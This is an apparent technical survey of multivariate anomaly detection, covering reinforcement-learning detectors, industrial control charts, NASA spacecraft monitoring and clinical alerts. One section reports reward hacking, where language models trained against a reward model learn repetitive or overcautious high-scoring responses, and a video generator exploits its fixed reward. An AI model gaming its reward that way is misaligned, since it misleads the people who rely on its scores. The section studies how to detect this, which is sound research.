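Averaged over all nine anomalies, PEDM scored 0.874, a kernel density estimate 0.730 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.649. But PEDM's good ranking did not lead to early alarms. With its threshold set at the highest score among held-out ordinary transitions, it took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. These results come from one simulated environment and one trained agent.

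### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later ran a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, adding five environments: a swinging two-part arm, three simulated walking or running bodies, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. They trained ten agents in each environment and set the severity of every anomaly before running any detector.

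One of the added detectors was DEXTER, which Linas Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024. It summarises the recent history of each feature and passes that summary to a separate isolation forest for that feature, so it never compares features with each other.

The researchers' own detector, ACTI, uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. ACTI compares how well the two models fit, measures how far the result is from normal for that step, and averages over 20 steps. A simpler version, STI, leaves out the actions.

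All figures in the table are matched-time AUROCs. The first column of scores averages the four anomalies that the researchers could control in every environment: noise, features set to zero, a sudden shift of all features, and a stuck actuator. The second column averages the published results for the correlation break over the five environments where they could control it. The last two columns give the scores for observation delay in the only environments where it qualified.

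| Detector | What it examines | Four common anomalies | Correlation break | Delay, lander | Delay, Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | one state, features jointly | 0.827 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kernel density | one state, features jointly | 0.715 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| DEXTER | history of each feature separately | 0.905 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| STI | change of state | 0.949 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
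| PEDM | change of state given the action | 0.917 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ACTI | change of state given the action | 0.958 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The four common anomalies are a weak test of joint novelty, because noise, zeros and shifts also give single features unusual values. The correlation break is a better test. DEXTER cannot detect a broken relationship between features, so its score of 0.77 must come from the jumps within each feature. The Mahalanobis distance and the kernel density use one state at a time, so they cannot detect jumps, and their scores reflect only the unfamiliar combinations.

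The Mahalanobis distance did much better than the density estimate. The gap was widest for a simulated humanoid with 45 features, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 and the density estimate scored 0.53. This agrees with the theory that density estimates need far more data as features are added.

On the delayed lander, every detector in the table that ignores actions scored close to chance, while PEDM and ACTI, which use actions, reached 0.73 and 0.68. The use of actions explains the Breakout results less well, because STI and DEXTER did better than PEDM there.

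DEXTER was also slow, taking about 18 milliseconds to score a transition. ACTI took less than 2 microseconds, and the Mahalanobis distance took even less.

ACTI compares forward and backward models, but the forward model alone, with the same averaging and correction for each step, had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues, who had expected the comparison to explain ACTI's success, recommend the simpler detector.

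### Adding a joint state-action distance

A transition model cannot detect that an agent has entered unfamiliar states if each step still follows predictably from the last. Mittag and colleagues therefore tested a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, both by itself and combined with ACTI.

Adding the distance brought no discernible benefit. It changed the average AUROC by −0.001 and delayed alarms by almost five steps. The distance alone scored 0.862, better than the state alone (0.827) but well below the transition models. The combination did beat ACTI on the swinging arm, 0.966 to 0.951.

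This result is weaker evidence against joint distances than it may seem, because none of the four common anomalies is designed to produce the predictable but unfamiliar states the distance was meant to detect. A steady leak in the pump would produce such a state. Once pressure has settled at 2.4 bar and speed at 2,350 rpm, each reading is much like the one before. A transition model might flag the initial drop and then stop, whereas a Mahalanobis distance would keep flagging the state.

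### Novelty defined by transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as novel if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. Two states that are each familiar can therefore form a novel pair.

The detector has five neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. A transition that was rare or absent in training should be hard to reconstruct. The detector compares the five networks' reconstruction errors with errors on transitions from the training environment, and raises an alarm only if all five reach a threshold.

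The threshold is set using only ordinary transitions, so at best it can fix the rate of false alarms. Prashant and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing a rate of correct detections, but that rate depends on how large the errors on novel transitions are, which ordinary data can't determine.

They tested the detector in four simulated environments with two kinds of change. They altered physical settings such as gravity or mass, or they randomly perturbed the agent's actions. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four environments:

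| Detector | Altered physics | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prashant and colleagues' method | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PEDM | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DEXTER | 0.58 | 0.79 |

DEXTER did best on perturbed actions and was not far above chance on altered physics, probably because random actions make individual features jitter, while a change in gravity mainly alters how one state leads to the next.

### A controller that switches on distance

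*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes using a detector to switch between two controllers for a particle accelerator with 22 focusing magnets. A trained agent adjusts the magnets quickly under familiar conditions. If the beam looks unfamiliar, a slower controller takes over and searches for better settings without relying on training data.

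The detector receives 16,000 numbers that describe the beam's width and slope along its path. A neural network compresses them to three, and the detector computes their squared Mahalanobis distance from a standard normal distribution. Because that distribution has no correlations and unit variances, this is the squared straight-line distance from the origin. The distance therefore reflects how the original measurements depend on each other only if the compression captures it.

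In a simulation, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre. The distance rose from roughly 2–4 for typical beams to 5–6 for the largest shifts. If these are squared distances, the largest shifts are not very unusual, since about one ordinary beam in nine would exceed 6 under the assumed distribution. If they are plain distances, typical beams already exceed the expected average of 1.6. The threshold therefore has to be set from measured distances, as the researchers propose.

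Compression to three numbers could also hide a broken relationship between measurements. In this simulation the reconstruction error rose with the distance, so it could serve as a second warning. The researchers leave a full test of the switching controller to future work.

### Distances inside learned reward models

Developers often cannot write down reward features for language models, so they train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its scores as the reward. The language model may learn to produce high-scoring responses that people would not like, such as repetitive or overcautious ones.

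Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a Mahalanobis distance to find suspect responses. Their reward model has an internal layer trained to keep information about people's preferences and discard the rest. They estimate the mean and covariance of this layer's outputs for responses written before reinforcement learning, then measure how far later responses are from that mean, scaled by the covariance. They count a response as suspect if less than 1% of the earlier responses would be that far from the mean, assuming a normal distribution.

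Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the others. They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. When GPT-4 compared responses from one of the language models trained with and without this penalty, the version with the penalty won 28 to 41% of comparisons, depending on the test set, lost 16 to 28%, and tied in the rest.

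The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so the result depends on how the internal features were learned, as was also true of the Mahalanobis distance on image networks. An outlier by this distance may have an extreme value or an unfamiliar combination of values.

In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) reports a case that looks more like an extreme value than an unseen combination. When a generator was trained against a fixed reward model, its videos moved beyond the high-scoring end of the real videos, and all of them received high rewards. Only 1.3% of nearest-neighbour pairs matched a real video with a generated one. A range check along the direction of rising scores would probably have caught many of the generated videos.

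A short distance from the training data can also be misleading. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares language models trained with weaker or stronger pressure to stay close to their starting point. Under stronger pressure, their responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the reward model was more uncertain. The distance measure used the angle to the average training example and did not account for correlations between features. Such a measure can rate an unfamiliar combination near the centre as very ordinary, as with the pump stuck at half load.

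## Process monitoring in industrial plants and spacecraft

Chemical plant operators traditionally monitor measurements on *control charts*, each of which plots one variable over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Using one chart per variable amounts to a range check on every variable at each reading. Kourti and MacGregor (1995) plotted two correlated variables to illustrate what they called "the misleading nature of univariate charts".

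### Hotelling's bombs

The first joint control charts came from wartime tests of bombsights. Aircraft dropped sample bombs on a target, and inspectors had to decide which misses were bad enough to count as defective. Each bomb had a range error, along the line of flight, and a deflection error, to the side.

*A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951) explains why an ellipse around the target is a better limit than a circle for accepting bombs. Deflection errors were larger than range errors and slightly correlated with them, so ordinary bombs fell in an elliptical pattern. An ellipse that holds 99% of ordinary bombs has a smaller area than a circle that holds 99%, because it covers the ground where they fall most densely. Bombs with a defect that scatters them widely land in any region roughly in proportion to its area, so fewer of them pass if the region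 is small. If deflection varies twice as much as range, the circle has about 1.5 times the area of the ellipse and passes about 1.5 times as many of these bombs.

The statistic that defines the ellipse is T², the squared Mahalanobis distance with a covariance matrix estimated from earlier bombs. For two variables measured from a known centre, such as the target, Hotelling gives the exact probability that an ordinary bomb exceeds a limit t:

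P(T² > t) = (1 + t/n)^(−(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of degrees of freedom in the covariance estimate, roughly the number of earlier bombs. The 1% limit is 12.5 for n = 20 and 9.4 for n = 256, compared with 9.2 if the covariance is known. Hotelling's first charts used the known-covariance limits. He later found that these limits were appreciably wrong for the charts that summed T² over several bombs, even with n = 256. The correction grows quickly as variables are added, as the false alarm rates for 50 features showed.

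### The residual statistic

By the 1990s, plant computers were recording large numbers of variables, many of them nearly redundant. MacGregor and Kourti (1995) describe how engineers responded by first compressing the data with projection methods such as *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the training data vary most. Let x be a state's deviation from the mean, let the columns of P be the directions kept, and let λₖ be the variance along direction k. The engineer then charts two numbers:

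T² = Σ tₖ²/λₖ, where t = Pᵀx

Q = ‖x − PPᵀx‖²

This T² measures how far the state has moved along the usual directions of variation. Q, also called the *squared prediction error*, measures how far the state is from any combination of those directions.

Suppose two thermometers on a reactor normally rise and fall together. Each has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their correlation is 0.98. PCA keeps the direction in which both rise equally, with a variance of 7.92, and drops the direction in which they separate, with a variance of 0.08. If a and b are the deviations of the two readings from their means, the formulas become

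T² = (a + b)²/15.84

Q = (a − b)²/2

For normal data, the 99% limits are 6.6 for T² and 0.53 for Q.

| Change | T² | Q | Single charts (limits ±6 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up 2 °C | 1.0 | 0 | no alarm |
| Both up 7 °C | 12.4 | 0 | alarm |
| One up 2 °C, the other down 2 °C | 0 | 8 | no alarm |
| One up 2 °C, the other unchanged | 0.25 | 2 | no alarm |

If both temperatures rise by 7 °C, the reactor is unusually hot, but the temperatures still move together as usual, so only T² responds. If one rises by 2 °C and the other falls by 2 °C, each is only one standard deviation from its mean and T² is zero, but Q is 15 times its limit. An engineer therefore needs to chart both statistics to detect both problems.

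A T² computed on both temperatures without compression would detect both problems. It equals the T² above plus Q/0.08, which is 100 for the opposed temperatures. With many sensors, however, dividing by small, poorly estimated variances causes false alarms. Q avoids this division, but it gives a deviation of 0.3 °C the same weight whether that direction normally varies by 0.3 °C or by 0.01 °C.

Q covers the components that Hojjati and colleagues discarded in their truck comparison. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), on heating and ventilation, notes that faults usually show up in Q rather than T². It divides each statistic by its limit and adds the results. This gives operators a single chart but hides which kind of deviation caused the alarm. Using two charts can still simplify monitoring. *Comparison of Multivariate and Univariate Statistical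 Process Control and Monitoring Methods*, by Leger, Garland and colleagues, replaced 11 separate charts with two.

### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Most published tests of these statistics use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one at the Eastman Chemical Company. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) describes the usual test, which has 52 variables, 21 faults and 500 fault-free training samples. Each test run has 960 samples, taken three minutes apart, and the fault begins at sample 161. The faults include step changes, random variations, a slow drift and sticking valves.

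With 15 principal components, *Explainability* (2021) reports average detection rates of 62% for T² and 75% for Q. The detection rate is the share of samples taken after a fault starts that raise an alarm, so a fault with a rate of 50% may still have been noticed. If each chart has a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the two together raise up to ten false alarms a day at this sampling rate. The true number may be higher, because the limits depend on estimates from only 500 samples.

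Three faults are notoriously hard to detect: faults 3 and 9, which disturb the temperature of one feed, and fault 15, a sticking cooling-water valve. The plant's control loops compensate for most of their effect, so little remains for either statistic to measure. For slowly developing faults, engineers can add up small deviations over time in a *cumulative sum*. According to *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020), this lets PCA detect them, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

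PCA can also miss a fault that affects only a small part of a large system. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the plant together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA detected none of the simulated faults. The paper attributes this to control loops that make the relationships between variables nonlinear, though the nine healthy copies would also dilute the signal.

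In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) compared other methods with single-variable limits on 17 of the faults, leaving out the three hardest. Limits at three standard deviations classified an average of 73% of samples correctly, while a version of PCA that used only the residual averaged 63%. The best method, at 89%, was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one sensor from all the others.

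PCA's poor result probably reflects a badly set threshold. On fault 19, it classified only 8.9% of samples correctly. In the standard test, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 16.7% correctly, because 160 of the 960 samples are fault-free. PCA must therefore have flagged at least 75 of those 160 samples, a false alarm rate of at least 47%.

The regressions are better evidence that joint monitoring helps. On five faults, they misclassified only 3 of 960 samples, so they raised at most three false alarms in any of those runs. One of the five was fault 5, a change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. Single-sensor limits classified only 41% of samples correctly on this fault. The control loops return most readings to their usual values afterward, but the cooling-water flow stays higher than those readings would normally require.

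### Tests on a real plant's records

High scores on simulated data may not carry over to real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to records from a 143-channel sodium test loop and to data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Most of the disturbances kept each reading within its usual range.

On the sodium loop, an alarm on single-channel limits raised no false alarms but missed almost all the affected readings. Even at the highest severity, it flagged a median of 11% of them. Blakely then tested 11 detectors at a threshold that allowed about three false alarms a day. They included four classical methods: T², the PCA residual, an isolation forest and a detector of sudden changes. At the second of four severity levels, the best of these four flagged nearly every affected reading for seven of nine disturbances.

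But one disturbance that a classical detector caught completely on the simulator had a detection rate of 6% on the real loop. The neural networks did well on some simulated disturbances but never exceeded 12% on the real loop. Choosing the best of four methods after the fact inflates the classical group's results, and the test periods were part of the training data. Blakely also cites a comparison of 30 methods in which scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator.

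### NASA's Inductive Monitoring System

Spacecraft controllers face the same problem as plant operators, and NASA has used a joint monitor in live operation. *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* (Iverson, 2005) describes the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), which replaces one set of wide ranges with many sets of narrower ones.

IMS reads the training states in order. The first state becomes a cluster, and IMS compares each later state with the nearest existing cluster:

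- If the state is inside the cluster's box, nothing changes.
- If it is outside but within a distance that the user chooses, the box expands to include it.
- If it is further away, it starts a new cluster.

The suspected pump leak would fall outside every box, as it did when the training data were split into two groups. IMS reports how far a new state is from the nearest box and how much each variable contributes to that distance.

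### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam had struck the left wing and damaged its heat protection. Controllers saw no sign of the damage until re-entry, more than two weeks later. Spaceflight Now reported that the first unusual heating in the telemetry sent to the ground was in a brake line in the left landing gear bay at 8:52:17 a.m. The shuttle broke up less than ten minutes later.

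After the accident, Iverson ran IMS on temperatures recorded during the launch. He trained it on data from ten earlier Columbia flights, using four sensors in each wing. Because the weather differed between flights, he expressed three of the temperatures relative to the fourth. He scaled the output so that a score of 20 corresponded to twice the standard deviation of the distances in ordinary flights.

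The scores for both wings were low until shortly after the foam strike. The left wing's score then rose well above 20, to nearly three times the right wing's score, which stayed below the threshold. This difference makes it less likely that something affecting the whole launch, such as the weather, caused the alarm.

Mission control's tools detected nothing during the launch, so the individual temperatures presumably stayed within their alarm limits. But Iverson does not list those limits or test the sensors one at a time. Expressing the temperatures relative to one sensor already captures part of their joint behaviour, so three ordinary control charts of the relative temperatures, with limits set from the same ten flights, might also have raised the alarm.

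The analysis is good evidence that the launch data contained a warning. It can't establish how often the monitor would have raised false alarms, because Iverson chose the wings and the launch phase knowing what had happened. Even if the monitor had raised no alarms on the ten earlier flights, a false alarm rate of one flight in four would still be plausible. The analysis also can't show whether controllers would have decided to inspect the left wing after seeing its score rise without an explanation.

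### Gyroscopes, ammonia and wing impacts

Iverson's *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* gives two more retrospective cases from the International Space Station. In 2002, one of the gyroscopes that control the station's orientation failed. IMS, trained on data from the month before, would have flagged it more than 14 hours earlier. The high score came mainly from strong vibration, so a limit on vibration alone might also have worked.

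In January 2007, a gas bubble formed in a cooling loop that normally holds liquid ammonia. Controllers noticed it on 9 January. IMS, using 23 variables and 185 days of training data, detected the first signs near the end of 2 January. It also produced a large spike on 6 January, when controllers had deliberately changed a temperature setting.

Data from the shuttle's wing sensors were used to test IMS on new launches. After the Columbia accident, NASA fitted 132 accelerometers along the wings to detect impacts, and engineers inspected the data by eye after each launch. For one launch in 2006, they found 31 possible impacts and classed six as critical. IMS flagged 334 events, including all six critical ones and 20 of the other 25.

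The other 308 events were mostly vibrations of the whole vehicle, which NASA later developed a way to remove automatically. None of the possible impacts had damaged the shuttle. The monitor was useful for directing the engineers' attention, but its raw output contained more than ten times as many events as they had found by eye.

### Finding the faulty sensor

An alarm from a joint statistic does not show which variable caused it. The usual remedy is a *contribution plot*. Q is a sum of squared residuals, one per sensor, so the plot shows how much each sensor contributes to Q.

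However, contributions can spread from a faulty sensor to healthy ones, an effect called *smearing*. In the reactor example, suppose one thermometer reads 2 °C too high and the other is correct. PCA fits the readings as a rise of 1 °C in both, which leaves residuals of +1 and −1. The two thermometers get equal contributions, although only one is faulty.

Smearing can even make the wrong sensor look faulty. If the first thermometer normally varies twice as much as the second, and the engineer does not rescale the readings, the second contributes 80% of Q when the first is faulty. Adding sensors helps. With ten thermometers that normally move equally, a single faulty one contributes 90% of Q.

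Reconstruction-based contributions correct for smearing. For each sensor, the engineer replaces its reading with the value that makes Q smallest and scores the sensor by how much Q falls. If a single sensor is faulty and noise is negligible, no other sensor can score higher than the faulty one, although with only two thermometers the scores still tie. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) applied this approach to a related statistic on fault 5 of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The approach identified four affected variables, including the condenser's cooling-water flow, more successfully than ordinary contributions did.

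Another option is to test specific relationships. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* (2002) starts from an engineer's map of which variables affect which, then uses T² to check whether each link still holds. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, this method detected and identified faults better than PCA. An engineer can also use the joint statistic only to raise the alarm, then inspect the single-variable charts.

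### When normal operation changes

Joint monitors also raise alarms when a plant or spacecraft starts operating in a new but legitimate way. When NASA prepared to test its Ares I-X rocket in 2009, there were no earlier flights, so engineers trained IMS on data from similar shuttle equipment. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the anomalies IMS flagged were all differences between shuttle and Ares operations, and that the monitored equipment had no failures.

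One remedy is to retrain the monitor. IMS has monitored the space station's cooling system since June 2009. Between then and 2012, NASA regularly updated the monitor's training data as new modules and equipment changed the system. Retraining is risky, though, because a slow fault in the new data becomes part of the monitor's baseline. If the pump's leak grew gradually and the engineer retrained every month, each month's pressure might look normal compared with the previous month's.

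Engineers can instead keep a separate model for each mode of operation. To monitor the loading of hydrogen fuel on the shuttle, NASA divided the process into up to eight phases and built 40 sets of clusters, covering each phase of each subsystem. Software switched between them as loading progressed. A factory that changes products may need the same arrangement. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how flow rates, pressures and temperatures in the Tennessee Eastman simulator all differ between making two products in equal amounts and making them in a 90/10 ratio.

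Using a separate model for each operating mode requires enough data from every mode, and rare modes such as start-up provide little. In Blakely's records from the sodium loop, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady operation and none were start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that neural networks could outperform the classical detectors in a plant that often changes state, but the records contain too few such changes to test this.

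## Medical records and values that are abnormal only in context

A *contextual anomaly* is a value that is abnormal only given the values of other features. Doctors check for this when they compare a child's height with the heights of other children of the same age. An engineer who keeps a separate model for each mode of operation does the same by comparing each reading with the model for its mode.

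To find such values, a detector divides the features into a context x, such as age, and a response y, such as height. The joint probability of the two is always a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x)

A joint detector uses the probability of the context and the value occurring together, whereas a contextual detector uses only the probability of the value given the context. The two can disagree when the context is rare, because the joint probability can be low even if the value is normal for that context.

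Suppose a clinic has records of 10,000 girls, of whom 2,000 are aged two and ten are aged 15. Heights are normally distributed in both age groups, with a mean of 86 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm for the two-year-olds, and a mean of 162 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm for the 15-year-olds.

| Girl | p(age) | p(height given age), per cm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 2, 95 cm | 0.2 | 0.0015 | 0.00030 |
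| Aged 15, 162 cm | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.000057 |

The product is about five times lower for the 15-year-old, so a joint detector ranks her as more unusual, although her height is exactly average for her age. A contextual detector flags the two-year-old, whose height is three standard deviations above the average for that age. A range check on height flags neither of them.

In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) simulated children's heights and ages from the World Health Organization's growth curves. An isolation forest missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age and flagged girls whose age was rare in the data. Similarly, in hospitals, ordinary anomaly detection tends to pick out patients with rare diseases, although the aim may be to find unusual treatment, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based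 clinical monitoring and alerting*.

For two standardised normal features x and y with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = x² + (y − ρx)²/(1 − ρ²) is the sum of a term for x alone and a term for y given x. A contextual detector keeps only the second term. With a correlation of 0.9, the state (4, 3.6) has a D² of 16, well above the usual limit of 9.2, but all of it comes from the first term because y is exactly the value predicted from x.

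A detector that ignores p(x) may not flag an unfamiliar context. For example, a model could predict a height for a 15-year-old even if the clinic had no records of patients that age. *AD-MERCS* (2023) describes a detector that separately reports odd behaviour in a normal context and membership of an anomalous context.

### How conditional detectors work

Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, warn that people soon stop using software that reports too many unremarkable points. They call the context "environmental attributes" and the response "indicator attributes". Their model describes each group of attributes with its own set of normal clusters, U₁, U₂ and so on for the environment and V₁, V₂ and so on for the indicators. It then learns how often cases from each environmental cluster fall into each indicator cluster. For a new case,

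p(y given x) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ given x) · Σⱼ P(Vⱼ given Uᵢ) · p(y given Vⱼ)

The prediction hardly changes within an environmental cluster, so a small pump leak could go undetected, as it did when range checks covered two groups of states.

Regression avoids this by predicting y directly from x. The simplest version is the *Z-score*, which doctors have long used:

Z = (y − f(x)) / S

Here f(x) is the predicted response and S is the typical prediction error. Using a single S for all contexts can mislead. If S were 5 cm for girls of every age, the two-year-old who is 95 cm tall would have a Z of 1.8, below the usual threshold of 2.

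In 2023 Zhong Li and Matthijs van Leeuwen published QCAD, which estimates the whole distribution of the response. For each new case, it finds the training cases with the most similar contexts and fits a *quantile regression forest* to them. The forest's decision trees sort cases into small groups by context, and QCAD estimates the percentiles from the responses in the new case's groups. If the new response falls between two percentiles that are far apart, few similar cases had a response like it, so it gets a high score. Unlike a Z-score, QCAD can flag a value midway between two common responses.

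Bindini and colleagues keep the Z-score but let S vary with the context. They model the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation with separate *Gaussian processes*, which are flexible regression models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Where the data contain few similar contexts, the score comes with a wide interval, so a doctor can see not to rely on it.

They tested the method on five public datasets, shifting some responses by 10 to 50% of the response's range and leaving the context unchanged. The average AUROC was 0.95 for their method, 0.93 for QCAD, 0.91 for the plain Z-score and 0.74 for an isolation forest on all features. The test favours contextual detectors by design, since only the response changed. The Z-score's good result is more informative because earlier comparisons had left it out.

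They also tested the method on the width of the aorta in 351 patients with a heart valve defect, with age, sex, weight and height as context. The method beat QCAD, but they counted an aorta as dilated if it was wider than 40 mm, whatever the patient's size. A range check on the width would have scored perfectly, so we can learn little from this result about the value of context.

Several responses can each be normal for the context but abnormal together. Bindini and colleagues leave this case to future work, and give the example of an aorta with an odd shape but normal diameters. *MCODE* (2015) had already proposed a method for several responses, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CAD*, use a neural network. They mix a case's responses b with random noise z in varying proportions,

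x_t = (1 − t)z + tb

and train the network to recover b − z from the mixture, the context and t. If the responses suit the context, the network's guesses are fairly accurate. The anomaly score is the average error over 256 mixtures, with a cap so that no single response can dominate.

One experiment used three responses whose signs, taken together, had to match the context. Any one or two of the responses had the same distribution in both contexts. The network scored the wrong context higher than the right one in every test pair, while a version that scored each response separately was right half the time.

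On 20 real datasets with planted anomalies, the new method and QCAD were almost level on AUROC, with average ranks of 2.05 and 2.10 among 14 detectors. But on three medical datasets (heart failure, hepatitis and liver disease), the histogram score, which scores each feature separately and ignores context, did best. To plant each anomaly, Li and colleagues had shifted all of a case's responses, each by at least 10% of its range. In skewed medical data, where most values are near the bottom of the range, a downward shift often produces a value that no patient has had, so many of these anomalies were probably not contextual.

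### Who chooses the context

Usually a person decides which features are context. Li and colleagues assume this division is given. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, predicted the medication of intensive care patients from five features: diagnosis, age, sex, care unit and a severity score. They chose these partly because every patient had them at admission.

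Choosing the wrong context features can cause both misses and false alarms. Without age, the clinic cannot tell that the two-year-old is too tall. Including a feature that the fault also affects can hide the fault too. Suppose an engineer predicts the pump's pressure from its speed and from a second pressure gauge further along the pipe. A leak lowers the readings on both gauges, so the low reading on the first matches the prediction and the detector raises no alarm.

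King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, choose the context automatically by trying candidate features and keeping the one that gives the lowest error on held-out data early in training. They use only one context feature because combining several would leave too few cases in each context. In their example, a large data transfer is normal for a user who makes backups but suspicious for a database administrator.

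The criterion finds a feature that makes the others predictable, but it cannot show whether unusual values of that feature are harmless. That depends on what the detector is for. In the aorta study, weight is only context, but a doctor screening for obesity would want an alert about a very high weight.

### Alerts about unusual treatment

In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) tested whether unusual treatment decisions indicate medical errors. They used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients from a Pittsburgh-area hospital, with 2,878 for training and 1,608 for testing.

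They described each patient's state every morning with 9,282 features, mostly from laboratory tests, medications and procedures. For each test or medication, they then trained a model to predict from this state whether doctors would order it. An algorithm chose the context, adding groups of features only if they improved the prediction. The anomaly score of a decision is

1 − P(y given x)

If the model predicts a 95% chance that a patient in this state will receive potassium and nobody orders it, the score is 0.95. The system also scores the decision against the patient's state the next morning and uses the lower of the two scores. An alert therefore disappears if a change in the patient's condition explains the decision.

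Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts about 100 patients. Three of them judged each alert, and it counted as useful if at least two agreed.

| Alert | Number | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 101 | 67 (66%) |
| Medication unexpectedly continued | 66 | 32 (48%) |
| Missing medication | 55 | 22 (40%) |
| All | 222 | 121 (55%) |

The share of alerts that were useful rose from 25% for the lowest scores to 66% for the highest. One useful alert concerned a patient who had stayed in hospital longer than planned, and nobody had renewed the order for a thyroid medication.

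Many of the false alerts came from missing context. The system recommended heparin, which prevents clotting, for a patient who was having another operation because of bleeding. That fact was only in the doctors' written notes, which the model did not use. In another case, the system recommended stopping a blood thinner because clotting was too slow, but the patient had a mechanical heart valve and needed slower clotting than most patients.

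The 55% is probably higher than a hospital would see at the same thresholds, because the researchers favoured high-scoring alerts when they picked 222 from 4,870 candidates. Two physicians reviewing the same alerts gave the same answer for only 59 to 80% of them, depending on the pair. The study also did not count the errors that the system missed.

A later report, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues' *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, covers 24,658 intensive care stays. Sixteen physicians judged alerts about missing orders, and 52% of the alerts were correct at a threshold that would produce 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A unit with 20 patients would get 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them correct. That may be tolerable, but both studies used past records, so they could not test whether busy doctors would start to ignore the alerts.

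### Laboratory tests and reference regions

A laboratory report is a range check. Beside each result is a *reference range*, which usually covers the middle 95% of values in healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one result outside its range is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real tests are often correlated, which lowers this figure but does not solve the problem. In 1970 Schoen and Brooks proposed replacing the two ranges for a pair of related tests with an ellipse that contains the results of 95% of healthy people. With more tests the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and the general term for both is *multivariate reference region*.

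Suppose two results have a correlation of 0.8 in healthy people. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other is within both ranges, but has a D² of 22.5, far above the 95% limit of 6.0. A patient who is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on both is outside both ranges, but has a D² of 5.4 and so falls inside the 95% ellipse.

Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood tests of iron levels in healthy young people. When the correlation between the tests was 0.8, separate ranges for each test flagged 7.8% of people, and a joint reference ellipse for both tests flagged 5%. The separate ranges missed 32% of the people the ellipse flagged, or about 1.6% of everyone, because each of their results was in range even though the combination was unusual. When the correlation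 was 0.3, the separate ranges missed only 13% of the people the ellipse flagged.

The simulation contains no sick people, so it shows that the ellipse controls false alarms but not that it detects disease. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan also report sensitivity and accuracy, but they calculate both by treating the ellipse's classifications as correct. Their second simulation, with skewed data, gives almost identical results for every correlation from 0.3 to 0.8, which suggests the simulated values were not actually correlated.

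Researchers have used the method on real people. *Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism* describes an ellipse of normal combinations of calcium and parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium. High calcium normally suppresses the hormone, so fairly high values of both can be a warning even if each is in range. But the ellipse excludes about 2.5% of a normal distribution by design, so a result outside it is not a diagnosis.

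Laboratories rarely use multivariate reference regions, which according to Kutsal Mergen and Karahan are hard to calculate and hard for physicians to interpret. A laboratory can print the range for a single test as two numbers beside the result, but it can't print an ellipsoid for 20 tests that way.

Joint reference regions need more data than separate ranges do. A region for 20 tests, estimated from 120 healthy people and using the usual chi-squared limit, would flag about 19% of new healthy people instead of the intended 5%.

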